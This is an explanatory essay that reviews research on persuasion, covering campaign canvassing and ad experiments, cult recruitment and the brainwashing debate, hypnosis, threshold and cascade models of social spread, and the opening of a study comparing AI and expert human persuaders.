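Field experiments on canvassing test persuasion one voter at a time. Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, combined 40 earlier experiments on American campaigns with nine new ones. Campaigns contacted some voters and left comparable ones alone, using doorstep visits, phone calls, letters and advertisements. The earlier experiments gave these average effects, in percentage points of vote choice:

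| Contact | Average effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| General election, final two months | 0.1 | −0.3 to 0.6 |
| General election, earlier, measured at once | 2.1 | −0.2 to 4.5 |
| General election, earlier, measured later | −0.6 | −2.5 to 1.4 |
| Ballot measures | 3.2 | 1.4 to 5.0 |
| Primaries | 4.5 | −1.4 to 10.4 |

Near a general election, the best estimate is that campaign contact persuades about one voter in 800. The nine new experiments, which focused on doorstep conversations, found an average effect of zero. Opposing campaigns can't have cancelled out the effect, because they didn't know which voters were in the control group.

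Kalla and Broockman attribute the pattern to party labels and competing information. By the autumn of a general election, most voters know which party they prefer and have heard the arguments they care about. In ballot measures and primaries, voters have no party label to choose by, so a canvasser's information can affect how they vote. The estimate for primaries is much less certain than the one for ballot measures.

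The new experiments also come close to the test the simple model requires, with the same persuaders working in several settings. All nine involved one canvassing organisation, and the same staff wrote every script. Its canvassers had larger effects than usual in a 2015 primary and a 2015 special election, and persuaded voters early in the 2016 cycle. Near the 2016 general election, nearly all the effects were zero. If the organisation's skill stayed roughly the same, the setting accounts for most of that change.

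Some canvassers may still be much more persuasive than these averages suggest, because the experiments did not estimate how much canvassers differed from one another. Two small experiments in which the candidates themselves knocked on doors found large effects of 21 and 42 points, but with wide uncertainty intervals of almost 0 to 41 and 5 to 80, respectively. Even if part of the effect is real, voters may respond more to the effort a candidate makes to visit them than to anything the candidate says.

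Canvassers can also do much better by finding the right voters. The organisation ran early experiments to learn which kinds of people responded, then concentrated on them. In one state, according to Kalla and Broockman, this produced 5.6 more votes for every 100 conversations in the presidential race than choosing voters by polling, experience and intuition. The gain came from an organisation large enough to run experiments, though a single persuader could claim such a gain as a talent for picking audiences.

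A different kind of conversation has had larger effects on an issue outside partisan contests. In a experiment Broockman and Kalla reported in 2016, 56 canvassers talked with voters for about ten minutes about prejudice against transgender people. They asked voters to recall a time when others had judged them for being different. Prejudice fell substantially and was still lower three months later. Both transgender and other canvassers succeeded, which suggests that much of the effect came from a method many people can learn. The experiment measured attitudes towards a group, though, and a vote for president may be much harder to change.

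### Advertisements

Advertisements allow a cleaner comparison between senders, because researchers can randomly assign which advertisement each viewer sees. During the 2016 American presidential campaign, political scientists tested 49 advertisements in 59 experiments with about 34,000 people. The effects were small and differed little by who paid for the advertisement, whether it attacked or promoted a candidate, which party the viewer favoured, or whether the viewer lived in a closely contested state.

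Part of this result also challenges the situational view, since neither a gifted sender nor a favourable context made much difference. However, professional campaigns may all make advertisements of similar quality, and the experiments measured the effect of a single viewing rather than a whole campaign.

The political scientist Lynn Vavreck told The New Republic that "there are no game-changers" among campaign advertisements, and the magazine concludes that volume matters more than artistry. She and two colleagues studied elections from 2000 to 2018 and found that television advertising had more effect in lower-profile races, such as those for the House of Representatives, than in presidential ones. This fits the canvassing results, because voters usually know less about the candidates in lower-profile races.

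In 2024, Luke Hewitt and colleagues analysed 146 experiments in which 51 American campaigns had tested 617 advertisements on more than 500,000 respondents. They found small but meaningful differences in how persuasive the advertisements were, and popular theories of persuasion were poor at predicting which would work. A campaign can gain by testing several advertisements and broadcasting the best, even if nobody on its staff could have picked it in advance. This mainly helps campaigns that can afford to show the best advertisement to a great many people.

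### Do politicians succeed only once?

Politicians seldom rise to power in a second country or crisis, but this is weaker evidence for the situational view than it looks. A politician who keeps power has no reason to start again elsewhere, and citizenship laws stop most politicians from trying in another country. Openings are also rare. If a brilliant politician finds an opening in only one political environment in ten, just one in a hundred will find openings in two given environments. Few would then succeed twice, even if their talent were completely general.

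The claim that nobody succeeds more than once is too strong. Critics of the situational view cite Lyndon Johnson, who entered the House of Representatives in 1937, became one of the most effective leaders the Senate has had, and pushed through the Civil Rights Act of 1964 as president. Luck can't easily explain his decades of success with individual legislators.

His record with voters was more mixed. He lost a Senate race in 1941 and won the decisive Democratic primary in 1948 by 87 votes, amid strong evidence of fraud. He lost the presidential nomination to John F. Kennedy in 1960. He won in a landslide in 1964, less than a year after Kennedy's assassination made him president.

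During his three years as vice president, Lyndon Johnson still knew many of the same senators, but he no longer controlled committee places or the Senate's timetable, and his influence over senators collapsed. It returned when he became president and again had favours to grant. Much of his influence therefore probably came from trading favours. He also seems to have had a real and lasting skill at reading and pressing individual politicians, but he used it almost entirely within one institution.

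## What explains the hold of cult leaders?

Cult leaders have got followers to give up careers, savings and families, and in a few cases their lives. In November 1978 more than 900 members of the Peoples Temple, an American religious movement led by Jim Jones, died at their settlement in Guyana, most of them from poison they took on his orders. People who see persuasiveness as an individual talent often cite such leaders as proof that one person can talk others into almost anything.

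Jones's earlier career gives them some support. He built a congregation in Indianapolis in the 1950s and later built larger ones in California, so his success didn't depend on one town or one crisis. The deaths are poor evidence of persuasive power, because much of what happened was coercion. About a third of the dead were children, armed guards surrounded the gathering, and the settlement lay deep in the jungle. The thousand or so people in Guyana were also only part of a movement with several thousand members, and probably the most committed part.

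### Charisma depends on followers

Cult leaders are usually said to have charisma, a term that Max Weber brought into social science in the early twentieth century. He distinguished three reasons why people accept someone's right to give orders. Under legal authority, they obey rules and whoever holds office under those rules. Under traditional authority, they obey whoever custom puts in charge. Under charismatic authority, they obey a person whom they believe to have exceptional, perhaps supernatural, powers.

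For Weber, it doesn't matter whether the leader really has these powers, as long as the followers believe he does. The leader also has to keep proving himself. A prophet whose miracles stop, or a warlord who keeps losing battles, will lose his authority as people stop recognising it.

This account combines the talent view and the situational view. Followers recognise one person rather than another, presumably because of something about that person. But the same qualities bring no authority among people who don't recognise them. In the simple model, Weber's charisma belongs largely to the interaction between persuader and setting. In the charisma training described earlier, the word instead meant a way of speaking that observers can rate.

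Weber also thought charisma could pass from a person to an office. *The Basis of Mormon Success* (Stark, 1998) applies this idea to Joseph Smith, who founded the Mormon church with five other men in 1830. A mob killed Smith in 1844, and later presidents of the church inherited his standing as a prophet. The church had 26,146 members in 1844 and 51,839 in 1850.

All of that growth came from the church's mission to Britain, which Smith never visited. Without the British converts, membership fell from 13,713 to 11,655, as some members followed rival leaders or stayed behind when the rest went west. Smith's death may well have hurt the church at home, but thousands of people who had never heard him speak kept joining overseas. They had reasons to join besides the preaching, as many were desperately poor and the church organised their passage to America.

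### How people join

The best-known account of conversion comes from a study of a group whose leader was on another continent. *Becoming a World-Saver* (Lofland and Stark, 1965) describes the first American followers of Sun Myung Moon, the Korean founder of the Unification Church, who claimed to be a new messiah. A missionary whom the paper calls Miss Lee arrived from Korea in 1959. She won five fully committed converts in two years, and by the end of 1964 the group had more than 150 members.

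Lofland and Stark concluded that a person had to meet seven conditions to become a fully committed member:

1. The person has felt acute strain for a long time, for example over a bad marriage or a thwarted ambition.
2. He or she looks to religion for a solution, not to psychiatry or politics.
3. The conventional churches have disappointed this person, who is searching for something else.
4. He or she meets the group at a turning point, such as a move, a business failure or the end of college.
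5. He or she forms a close bond with at least one member.
6. Ties to people outside the group are absent, or too weak to hold the person back.
7. He or she spends time with members every day, preferably in the same house.

Lofland and Stark compare the process to a funnel, because each condition leaves fewer people who might join. The first six conditions were enough for someone to profess belief, but only people who also met the seventh gave their lives to the cause. Lofland and Stark had complete information on 15 converts, all of whom fitted this pattern.

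Friendship usually came before belief. Miss Lee first won over a housewife, then two of the woman's neighbours, one neighbour's husband, and finally the husband's workmate. Lofland and Stark describe the final step as "coming to accept the opinions of one's friends." Ties outside the group could keep people from joining. One newly married student was close to joining, but his wife was unhappy among the members, and he left in tears while still thinking the message was probably true. He stopped believing only months later.

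Later researchers cut the list down. Snow and Phillips (1980), in *The Lofland-Stark Conversion Model*, tested the list on Nichiren Shoshu, a Buddhist movement in America, using a year and a half of fieldwork and 504 members' published testimonies. Members recalled an average of three personal problems from before they joined, which fits the first condition, but without a comparison group nobody can tell whether they had been unusually troubled. Ordinary Americans have problems too. In a 1957 survey, about 75 percent of adults reported difficulties in raising their children. Converts also reinterpret their past in light of their new beliefs, so their old life may seem worse than it did at the time.

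Snow and Phillips concluded that only close bonds and intensive interaction with members were essential. Greil and Rudy (1984) reached the same conclusion from ten case studies of different groups. According to an encyclopedia entry by Breschel, Lofland himself later said that the model was only an example of how to study one movement.

### Friends, relatives and strangers

In 1980, Rodney Stark and William Bainbridge published Mormon church records that can be used to compare success rates. The blog post *networks and religion ties that bind* (2014) gives the main figures.

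| How the missionaries met the person | Share who converted |
|---|---|
| Calling at the door | 0.1% |
| Covert referral by a church member | 7% |
| Open referral by a church member | 8% |
| In the home of a Mormon friend or relative | about 50% |

The same sort of young missionary works in every row, so differences in skill can't plausibly explain a 500-fold difference in results. Meeting in a friend's living room accounts for only part of the difference, because people who agree to such a meeting are often interested already. According to Stark, the missionaries mostly arrive after friends or relatives have done the early work. An article in the church's magazine advised members to build a friendship first and to play down religion while doing so. This is still persuasion, but ordinary members do most of it, and they succeed with people who already like them.

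Snow, Zurcher and Ekland-Olson (1980), in *Social Networks and Social Movements*, found a similar pattern in other movements. All but one of the groups they studied recruited more than half of their members through friends and relatives. The exception was the Hare Krishna movement, which required members to cut their outside ties and so had to recruit strangers in public places. These shares are weaker evidence than the Mormon success rates, because members may talk about their religion with friends more often than with strangers. Lewis (2014), in *Sects & Stats*, also shows that social networks are not always the main point of first contact, and that how a movement recruits can change as it develops.

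Personal ties also affect who stays. Everton's *Networks and Religion* describes a doomsday group that Stark and Bainbridge studied. Although all the members had the same leaders and doctrine, 14 percent of the leaders' close relatives left, compared with 25 percent of more distant relations, such as in-laws, and two-thirds of members with no relatives in the group.

### Counting everyone who was approached

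Most people who form an opinion of a cult leader see only the followers who stayed. Barker (1984), in *The making of a moonie*, avoided this by following people from an earlier stage. By the 1970s the British press was calling members of the Unification Church "Moonies" and reporting that the church brainwashed them. Barker, a sociologist, had become curious about one member, a Cambridge history graduate who had given up good career prospects to hand out tracts and sell flowers in the street.

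She tracked more than a thousand people who attended the church's residential workshops in the London area in 1979. In *Stepping out of the ivory tower* (2011), she recalls that 90 percent did not join and that most of those who joined left of their own accord within two years. According to a review of her book in The Spectator (1984), 10 percent of the guests joined for more than a week, and 4 percent were full-time members two years later.

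Wikipedia's *The Making of a Moonie* article quotes a writer who goes back one stage further and puts the share of all visitors to a Moonie centre who were still in the movement two years later at less than one in 200. The same writer gives a looser figure for joiners, fewer than 25 percent of workshop guests, but a similar one for those who stayed. If all the stayers had been to a workshop, 40 of them would imply at least 8,000 visitors. The result is a rough funnel for every 1,000 workshop guests:

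| Stage | People | Share who were full-time members two years later |
|---|---|---|
| Visited a centre | at least 8,000 | at most 0.5% |
| Attended a workshop | 1,000 | 4% |
| Joined for more than a week | 100 | 40% |
| Still full-time members after two years | 40 | 100% |

At least 7,960 of the people in the table did not stay with the movement, though Moon, his doctrine and his recruiters were the same for them as for the 40. The success rate would be lower still if the table included people who refused to speak to a recruiter in the street. A journalist who interviews only the 40 may well conclude that Moon is irresistible, because they have all reorganised their lives around him.

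Famous leaders have themselves survived a similar process. When Stark began comparing new religions, he noticed that almost every case study was of a group that had failed or soon would. Suppose 1,000 equally gifted prophets each start a group, and bad luck destroys half of the remaining groups every year. After ten years about one group will be left, and its leader will seem to have a gift that the other 999 lacked. Real groups don't survive by luck alone, but someone who studies only the successful ones can't tell how much of their success was luck.

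The workshops may have been quite persuasive even though few guests joined. Hardly any of the guests would have become full-time missionaries for Moon without some such contact, so the effect on this outcome may have been close to 4 percentage points. That is large for a decision that changes someone's whole life, given that campaign contact near an American general election shifts votes by about 0.1 points. Barker's critics have compared the workshops with the American evangelist Billy Graham's rallies, where about 1 percent of the audience came forward and then went home to their ordinary jobs. The comparison is only rough, because people who agree to a residential workshop with an unfamiliar religion are already unusual. The workshops couldn't be expected to recruit 4 percent of the general public.

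### The brainwashing dispute

Many parents blamed their children's conversions on isolation, dependence and control, rather than on the leader's gifts or the children's friendships. This theory grew out of research on Chinese political prisons. The American psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton interviewed 25 Westerners and 15 Chinese who had been through "thought reform", and in 1961 he described eight features of the environments that produced it. These included control over all communication, compulsory confession, stock phrases that cut off doubt, and a doctrine that overrode personal experience.

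Margaret Singer, a clinical psychologist who interviewed many former cult members, argued that cults could get similar results without a prison. In her account, a cult hides its real aims from the recruit, fills his time, and separates him from his old friends. It makes him dependent, then rewards and punishes him until new habits replace the old ones. The changes come in small steps, so he never sees where they are leading.

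Barker's figures are a serious problem for the strong version of this theory. If a technique overpowered the will, it would not fail with nine people in ten, and most of the others would not leave within two years. The psychiatrist Marc Galanter's *Psychological induction into the large-group* (1980) reported similar results from the United States. Galanter tested 104 people at Unification Church workshops that could last 21 days. After the first two days 71 percent dropped out, and only 9 percent eventually joined.

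Critics also objected to the evidence for brainwashing. Much of it came from former members, some of whom had been through "deprogramming", in which families paid someone to seize a relative and hold him until he renounced the group. Someone who has been through that has strong reasons to say that others made him join. Prison camps didn't convert many people either. Of the thousands of Americans whom Chinese and North Korean forces captured in the Korean War, 21 refused to go home. In 1987 the American Psychological Association declined to endorse a report by Singer's task force, saying it lacked scientific rigour.

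The dropout rate at workshops is no evidence against a weaker form of the theory. The sociologist Benjamin Zablocki argued that intense control matters mainly for keeping members, because it makes leaving harder. The workshop guests had not yet given anything up, while a member who has handed over his savings and broken with his family has far more to lose.

Singer's opponents also relied on some of the same factors. Two of Lofland and Stark's conditions are weak outside ties and the constant company of believers. They describe a German woman whom members pressed for 11 months to move from her apartment into their communal house. Two months after she moved in, her lukewarm belief had become total dedication. Galanter found that the people who joined had weaker outside ties than those who dropped out late in the workshops, although the two groups felt equally close to the church and accepted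 its beliefs to the same degree. This is the most direct evidence that isolation matters for joining as well as staying, but only about nine of the 104 people joined.

Some of the recruiting was deceptive too. Moon's early American followers looked for converts mainly by attending other religious meetings and posing as fellow seekers. Barker's London rates may not apply to every branch, because the church's camp at Boonville, California, was known for more systematic methods and apparently for better results.

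### Does the power lie with the leader or the setting?

Leaders usually create the conditions that hold their followers, or at least choose the people who create them. Miss Lee had been ill for two years and was bedridden when her servant took her to see Moon. She recovered, moved into his house and enjoyed his company, though she said she "could not agree with the message intellectually". Moon's personal appeal probably mattered a great deal in her case. But she then built the American branch without him, and a leader who wins over a few such disciples doesn't have to charm anyone else in person.

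This is evidence of a talent for attracting and organising a small circle of devoted people, which is narrower than an ability to persuade anyone of anything. Most of the later work needs no rare talent, because ordinary members can befriend newcomers, invite them to meals and share a house with them, and other groups can copy the method. A controlled setting does not guarantee belief either. Barker reports that a large majority of the first generation of children to grow up in the Unification Church have left it.

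To separate the leader's contribution from the setting's, researchers would have to put several leaders in charge of similar communities with similar recruits. Nobody has done this. The available evidence comes from places where the leader was absent, as Moon was from America and Smith from Britain. It suggests that a movement with a doctrine and committed members can convert strangers without its leader present, but it doesn't show that just anyone could have started the movement.

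### Hypnosis

Researchers who measure hypnosis have found that much depends on who is being hypnotised, although here too people tend to credit the persuader, and picture a strong will taking control of a weaker one. On the Stanford scale, a tester reads out a standard script and then makes 12 suggestions, for example that the listener's arm has become too stiff to bend. The score is the number of suggestions that take effect.

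In 1989 the psychologists Carlo Piccione, Ernest Hilgard and Philip Zimbardo reported on 50 people who had taken this test as Stanford students and took it again 10 and 25 years later. Scores on the first and second tests correlated at 0.64, the second and third at 0.82, and the first and third at 0.71. Few psychological traits are more stable over 25 years. So hypnosis does involve a lasting individual trait, but it is a trait of the listener, whereas the talent view proposes one in the persuader.

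The study can't show that all hypnotists are equally good, because a fixed script removes most of the ways in which they could differ. But the script works without a gifted reader, and experimenters have obtained similar responses with recordings. Stage hypnotists try out a few suggestions on the audience and keep the most responsive volunteers, so the rest of the audience sees a performer who seems able to control everyone he touches.

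Hypnosis also seems to add less to a person's influence than people think. In 1965 Martin Orne and Frederick Evans asked hypnotised people to do things that looked dangerous, such as picking a coin out of acid. Nearly all of them obeyed, but so did people who were only pretending to be hypnotised. Participants apparently trusted a university experimenter not to let anyone get hurt, which explains their obedience better than any power the hypnotist had over them.

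### Rasputin

Contemporaries suspected Grigori Rasputin of hypnotism too. He was a Siberian peasant with no office, money or education, yet he became a close adviser to the last Russian emperor, Nicholas II, and his wife Alexandra. If persuasiveness is an individual talent, this was a remarkable achievement. Russia had many wandering holy men, and Rasputin impressed bishops and society hostesses in St Petersburg before he met the imperial couple in 1905.

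But few parents can have been readier to believe in a healer. Their only son had haemophilia, and doctors could do almost nothing for him. Alexandra, born in Germany, was isolated at court and deeply religious. When Rasputin prayed, the boy seemed to get better, possibly because his mother grew calmer and the doctors left him alone. A few years earlier, the couple had put their faith in another healer, a Frenchman known as Monsieur Philippe, who promised Alexandra a son and convinced her that she was pregnant when she was not.

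Rasputin had much less success with people who didn't need him. The prime minister, Pyotr Stolypin, reportedly felt some force in Rasputin's stare, but mostly revulsion, and tried to have him sent away from the capital. Rasputin's political influence peaked after 1915, when Nicholas left to command the army and Alexandra gained more say in choosing ministers. In December 1916 he accepted a prince's invitation to a house where a group of conspirators led by the prince murdered him.

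## How do networks and timing decide what spreads?

Rasputin's influence rested on two people, both of whom he knew. A politician or an advertiser usually hopes that the people he reaches will bring in others he'll never meet. Whether those others join in depends partly on what they see their neighbours doing, so the same attempt can fail in one place and spread widely in another.

### A riot of one hundred and a riot of one

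Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, imagined 100 people in a square, each of whom would join a riot once enough others had joined. A person's *threshold* is the number of others who must be rioting before he joins. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with threshold 0 starts alone by breaking a window, which brings in the person with threshold 1. Those two bring in the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting.

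If someone with a threshold of 2 takes the place of the person with a threshold of 1, the same man still breaks the window, but nobody is willing to be the second rioter, so the riot ends with him. Newspapers would describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens with one troublemaker among them, even though the instigator is the same and the crowds' average thresholds differ by only 0.01.

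The general rule is short. Let F(x) be the share of the crowd whose thresholds are at or below x, with thresholds now written as shares of the crowd, and let r(t) be the share rioting at step t. Then

r(t + 1) = F(r(t))

and the riot stops growing when F(r) = r.

Chance alone can decide whether a riot spreads, because it can determine who is in the crowd. Granovetter supposed that a city's residents have thresholds spread evenly from 0 to 99 percent, and that 100 of them, picked at random, gather on any given evening. The crowd has a 37 percent chance of containing no instigator, and a 14 percent chance of containing one instigator but nobody with a threshold of 1 percent. About half of the crowds drawn from the same city would therefore produce at most one rioter.

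In this model, a persuader works by lowering thresholds. In the second crowd, he could set off the full riot by lowering one person's threshold from 2 to 1, but lowering someone else's from 50 to 49 would do nothing. An ability to lower everyone's threshold can matter too. Suppose the thresholds in a large crowd follow a bell curve with an average of 25 percent and a standard deviation of 10 points. Without a speaker, fewer than 1 percent of people riot. By my calculation from Granovetter's rule, a speaker who lowers everyone's threshold by 3 points gets about 3 percent to riot, and one who lowers it by 4 points gets practically everyone to riot. People would remember the second speaker as extraordinarily persuasive, though he is only slightly more persuasive than the first.

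Real crowds may depend less than this on exactly who is present. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a small amount of randomness in what individuals do reduces that dependence in a threshold model, presumably because someone occasionally joins a little early and fills the gap.

Thresholds are also hard to measure before anyone has acted. Granovetter describes a test by David Dozier, who used women's backgrounds to predict the spread of family planning in Korean villages. When background explained more than half the variation in thresholds, the threshold model predicted the spread far better than ordinary methods did. Below that level it did worse, and some of the background facts weren't available in advance.

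The economist Timur Kuran used thresholds to explain why the East European revolutions of 1989 came as a surprise. People who disliked communist rule had kept quiet about it, so even the dissidents couldn't see how close their neighbours were to joining them. In a poll taken a few months after the Berlin Wall fell, 76 percent of East Germans said the revolution had taken them completely by surprise. The Czech playwright Václav Havel, who had opposed his government for two decades, was in prison in the spring of 1989 and president by the end of December, though his writing had presumably not become much more persuasive in between.

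Many of the people in those crowds held the same views of communism as before but now thought it was safe to express them. A threshold describes when someone acts, and Granovetter states that people can act against their own beliefs, like the delinquent boys who stole cars mainly because none dared to back out.

### Do influential people start cascades?

If neighbours matter this much, a persuader might look for the most influential ones. In 1955, the sociologists Elihu Katz and Paul Lazarsfeld published *Personal Influence*, based on interviews with about 800 women in Decatur, Illinois. They asked who had influenced the women's choices in shopping, fashion, films and public affairs. They concluded that ideas often travel from the media to "opinion leaders", who are ordinary people with more knowledge or more contacts than most, and from them to everyone else.

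Katz and Lazarsfeld thought each topic had its own leaders, so the woman others consulted about hats was usually not the one they consulted about politics. That would be evidence against rating a person's persuasiveness with a single number. But in 1964 Alan Marcus and Raymond Bauer reanalysed the figures and found that the same people led on more than one topic more often than chance would produce.

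Someone who influences her friends can't necessarily start a *cascade*, a chain in which each person who adopts something prompts others to adopt it. Watts and Dodds (2007), in *Influentials, Networks, and Public Opinion Formation*, examined this with computer simulations of 10,000 people. Each person influenced a few others, chosen at random, and adopted an innovation once a certain share of the people who influenced him had adopted it. In the main runs, that share averaged 18 percent. One person adopted first, and the researchers compared cascades started by average people with cascades started by "influentials", the tenth of the population who influenced the most others.

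The density of the network mattered far more than who went first. A sparse network had too few links for the innovation to spread far, while in a dense one a single adopter was too small a share of anyone's contacts to persuade them to adopt. At densities in between, almost anyone could start a large cascade. When the average person influenced three others, influentials influenced about six, but the cascades they started were barely larger than those started by average people. People who would adopt after seeing just one contact do so did most of the spreading. Watts and Dodds compare this to a forest fire, whose size nobody would attribute to the spark.

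Watts and Dodds did find exceptions. In one version of their model, the best-connected person influenced 119 others instead of 12. Influentials then started cascades more than ten times the average size, but only when the network was barely dense enough for cascades to happen. They doubt that anyone influences more than 100 people by personal contact, and they left broadcasters and bloggers out of the study, so it doesn't cover people like Father Coughlin.

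The simulated influentials also have more contacts than other people, but are no more convincing to each one. In the threshold version, every adopter counts equally in a listener's decision. The simulations therefore test whether being well connected is enough to start a cascade. They provide little evidence about a person with ordinary connections who is unusually good at persuading people.

In *Everyone's an Influencer*, Bakshy, Hofman and colleagues (2011) tracked 74 million links that 1.6 million Twitter users posted over two months in 2009, and counted how many people reposted each one in a cascade from follower to follower. Most links were never reposted. The average cascade contained 1.14 people, including the person who posted the link.

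The researchers used data from each user's first month to predict how widely their links would spread in the second. Only the number of followers and how often those followers had reposted the user's earlier links improved the predictions. The predictions explained 98 percent of the variation in averages between groups of similar users, but 34 percent of the variation between individuals. Most users who started large cascades had many followers who had often reposted their links before, but so did a great many users who started none.

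A third of the variation is still a lot. Twitter users who did well in one month tended to do well in the next, which supports the claim that differences between persuaders last. But users keep their followers from month to month, as a salesman keeps his district, so we can't tell whether the consistent results come from the user or the audience.

Adding ratings of the links' content to the model didn't improve its predictions either. Paid raters judged 795 of the links, and the ones they found interesting spread further on average, but as Bakshy and colleagues point out, plenty of interesting links also failed to spread.

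None of this measures belief, since people repost articles they disagree with. Two users with the same interests may also post the same link independently. Twitter in 2009 showed posts in the order they arrived, and the number of followers may matter less on services that now choose posts for each user.

### Influence and susceptibility

When a message gets a response, the sender may be influential or the recipient may be easily influenced. *Identifying Influential and Susceptible Members of Social Networks* (Aral and Walker, 2012) describes an experiment that separated these explanations. It used a Facebook application for sharing opinions about films. Whenever one of 7,730 users did something on it, such as rating a film, the application automatically notified randomly chosen friends of that user, so users couldn't pick the friends most likely to respond. Over 44 days, the application sent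 41,686 notifications, and 976 friends adopted it.

Men were 49 percent more influential than women, measured by how much a notification from them raised a friend's rate of adoption. People over 31 were 51 percent more influential than people under 18. Married people were the hardest to influence. Influential people tended not to be susceptible themselves. Their friends were about as susceptible as anybody else's, which slightly favours the talent view because it means their influence didn't come simply from having easily led friends.

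But every notification had the same wording, and the senders didn't write it, so eloquence can't explain why some senders were more influential. Their friends may have trusted their taste in films, which depends partly on the friends. Aral and Walker also estimated influence for categories of people, such as single women over 31, and not for each individual. Some effects depended on both the sender and the recipient. Women had 46 percent more influence over men than over other women, a difference that one number per person can't represent. Aral and Walker say it isn't clear whether influence and susceptibility are general characteristics or depend on the product.

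### When one contact is not enough

News and diseases can spread through a single contact. Sociologists call something a *complex contagion* if people usually need to encounter it from several sources before they adopt it. A single tie between two distant groups carries news quickly, but someone who hears about a risky or unfamiliar behaviour through it may want to see another person try it first. Centola and Macy (2007) argued in *Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties* that such behaviour spreads across wide bridges, where several ties connect the same two groups.

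Centola (2010), in *The Spread of Behavior in an Online Social Network Experiment*, tested the idea on 1,528 people who had joined an online health community. He gave each person six or eight anonymous "health buddies" and randomly placed them in one of two kinds of network. A person's buddies tended to be buddies of one another in the clustered networks, but mostly not in the random ones. The number of buddies was the same in both. One randomly chosen member then sent invitations to register for a health forum, and each person who registered triggered invitations to their own buddies.

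Over six paired trials, an average of 54 percent of people in the clustered networks registered, compared with 38 percent in the random ones, and the behaviour spread more than four times as fast. People were significantly more likely to register after a second invitation than after one, and a third raised the likelihood slightly more. Reinforcement also seems to have affected whether people stayed interested. According to HealthDay, a medical news service, 15 percent of forum members with one buddy there returned, compared with more than 30 percent of those with two and more than 40 percent of those with three.

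The invitations were automatic and the first sender was chosen at random, so differences in persuasive skill can't explain the gap between the networks. A single persuader, however good, is only one source, and the listener may be waiting for a second. Sects that recruit through several friends at once don't have this problem, and an operator with many fake accounts, perhaps run by AI, could try to imitate those friends. Registering for a free forum is a small step, though, and Centola did not test whether an exceptionally persuasive first contact could have replaced the other two.

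### The same songs in different worlds

All of these studies leave open how much the quality of what spreads matters. In 2006, Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts published an experiment that could measure this because it repeated the same process several times. About 14,000 people visited a website to listen to 48 songs by little-known bands, rate them and download the ones they liked. Some visitors saw only the names of the songs and bands. Others also saw how often earlier visitors had downloaded each song. The software randomly divided this second group into eight "worlds", which all started with no downloads and developed separately.

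The researchers measured a song's quality by the choices of people who saw no download counts. "Lockdown" ranked 26th of the 48 songs by this measure, but it finished first in one world and 40th in another. A song among the five best by this measure had only about an even chance of finishing in a world's top five. When the researchers listed songs in order of popularity, which made the counts easier to notice, the hits became bigger and harder to predict.

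Quality still mattered, since the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well. Most of the uncertainty was about the large group in the middle. If persuaders resemble songs, a hopeless speaker won't found a mass movement, but it would be hard to predict which of the many competent speakers will. The comparison is limited because songs can't answer objections or try again after a failure, and a free download commits nobody to anything. People may also care less about what strangers think when they already have strong opinions on a question.

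### Is choosing the situation a talent?

Defenders of the talent view can accept nearly all of this and still have a good reply. Some people are surely better than others at deciding when to speak, to whom, and through which messenger. If situations matter so much, skill at finding the right ones should matter even more than skill at talking.

There is evidence that choosing messengers carefully makes a campaign more effective. In 2019, the economist Abhijit Banerjee and his colleagues reported an experiment in 521 villages in the Indian state of Haryana, where they wanted to spread news of vaccination camps. In some villages they told a few residents picked at random. In others they first asked villagers who would be good at passing on information, and told those people. The second method led to 22 percent more vaccinations a month. The researchers needed no special insight to choose these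 messengers, because they got the names by asking.

Bakshy and colleagues used hypothetical prices to calculate how much reposting an advertiser would get per dollar from different users. If every user charged one cent per follower and cost nothing to find, the least influential users would produce more than fifteen times as much reposting per dollar as the most influential. The most influential users would become the better buy only if finding each user cost about $1,000. The researchers advise advertisers to use many people at once, because only the average results are predictable.

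The same advice applies to choosing moments. Suppose an ordinary organiser's attempts set off a large cascade one time in 1,000, and a gifted organiser chooses occasions so well that his succeed one time in 200. With 100 attempts each, the ordinary organiser has about a 10 percent chance of at least one success, and the gifted one about 39 percent. Although the gifted organiser is five times as likely to succeed on each attempt, he will probably still fail in all 100. The ordinary one can match his chances through persistence, by making 500 attempts. So the skill is valuable, but it's hard to tell from luck over one career.

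More information would improve predictions only up to a point. In 2016, Travis Martin and colleagues used much richer data to predict the size of Twitter cascades, and their best models still explained less than half of the variation. The song experiment suggests why. All eight worlds started with the same songs and similar listeners, so even somebody who knew everyone's tastes could not have predicted in which world "Lockdown" would become a hit.

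A persuader can also be good at timing without foresight, by recognising an opening once it exists and moving quickly, which seems to be a more realistic skill. In January 1917 Lenin told an audience in Zurich that his generation might not live to see the decisive battles of the coming revolution. The tsar abdicated less than two months later. Lenin hadn't foreseen it, but he recognised the opening and was back in Russia by April and in power by November. When Justin Cheng and colleagues studied photographs spreading on Facebook in 2014, they could use a photograph's first five shares to predict whether the number of shares would double. They were right almost 80 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. A persuader who tries many things and backs whatever is already spreading can do well without knowing in advance which will succeed.

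A persuader can also try to build the situation. Miss Lee did this when she gathered her converts into one house, and so does a party that founds local branches before it needs them. Salganik and Watts later tested a cruder method by secretly reversing the songs' download counts, so that the least popular songs appeared to be the most popular. Most of the false hits then gained real popularity, which suggests that whoever controls what people believe about each other has considerable power. By the definition given at the start, this is manipulation. But the very best songs gradually climbed back, and visitors to the altered worlds downloaded less music overall.

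## What happened when AI and expert humans persuaded the same audience?

Politicians, missionaries and Twitter users face different audiences in different circumstances, so their records are poor measures of personal skill. Between October 2025 and May 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues ran the most direct test so far of how much the persuader matters. They removed most of these differences by having AI systems and human experts try to persuade listeners from the same pool, on the same issues and through the same chat window, without telling the listeners whether their partner was an AI or a human.

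The four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 listeners, who earned about £12 an hour. The human persuaders had to be online at the same time as the AI models, so the researchers opened the experiments for four hours a day and matched each listener with a persuader on arrival. The persuader and listener alternated messages for at most ten turns, and the listener could leave after two. The first three experiments used ten British policy proposals, such as keeping the monarchy, raising the state pension age and returning objects like the Parthenon Marbles.

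The first experiment compared AI with three groups. The random laypeople were ordinary online workers. The selected laypeople had won a separate four-round persuasion tournament, which began with 1,154 contestants. The elite debaters had competed at world championship level. In the second, some of the debaters returned after coaching, and the researchers also tested a slowed-down AI. The third included 19 canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 canvassing conversations in their careers. The fourth measured donations instead of opinions.

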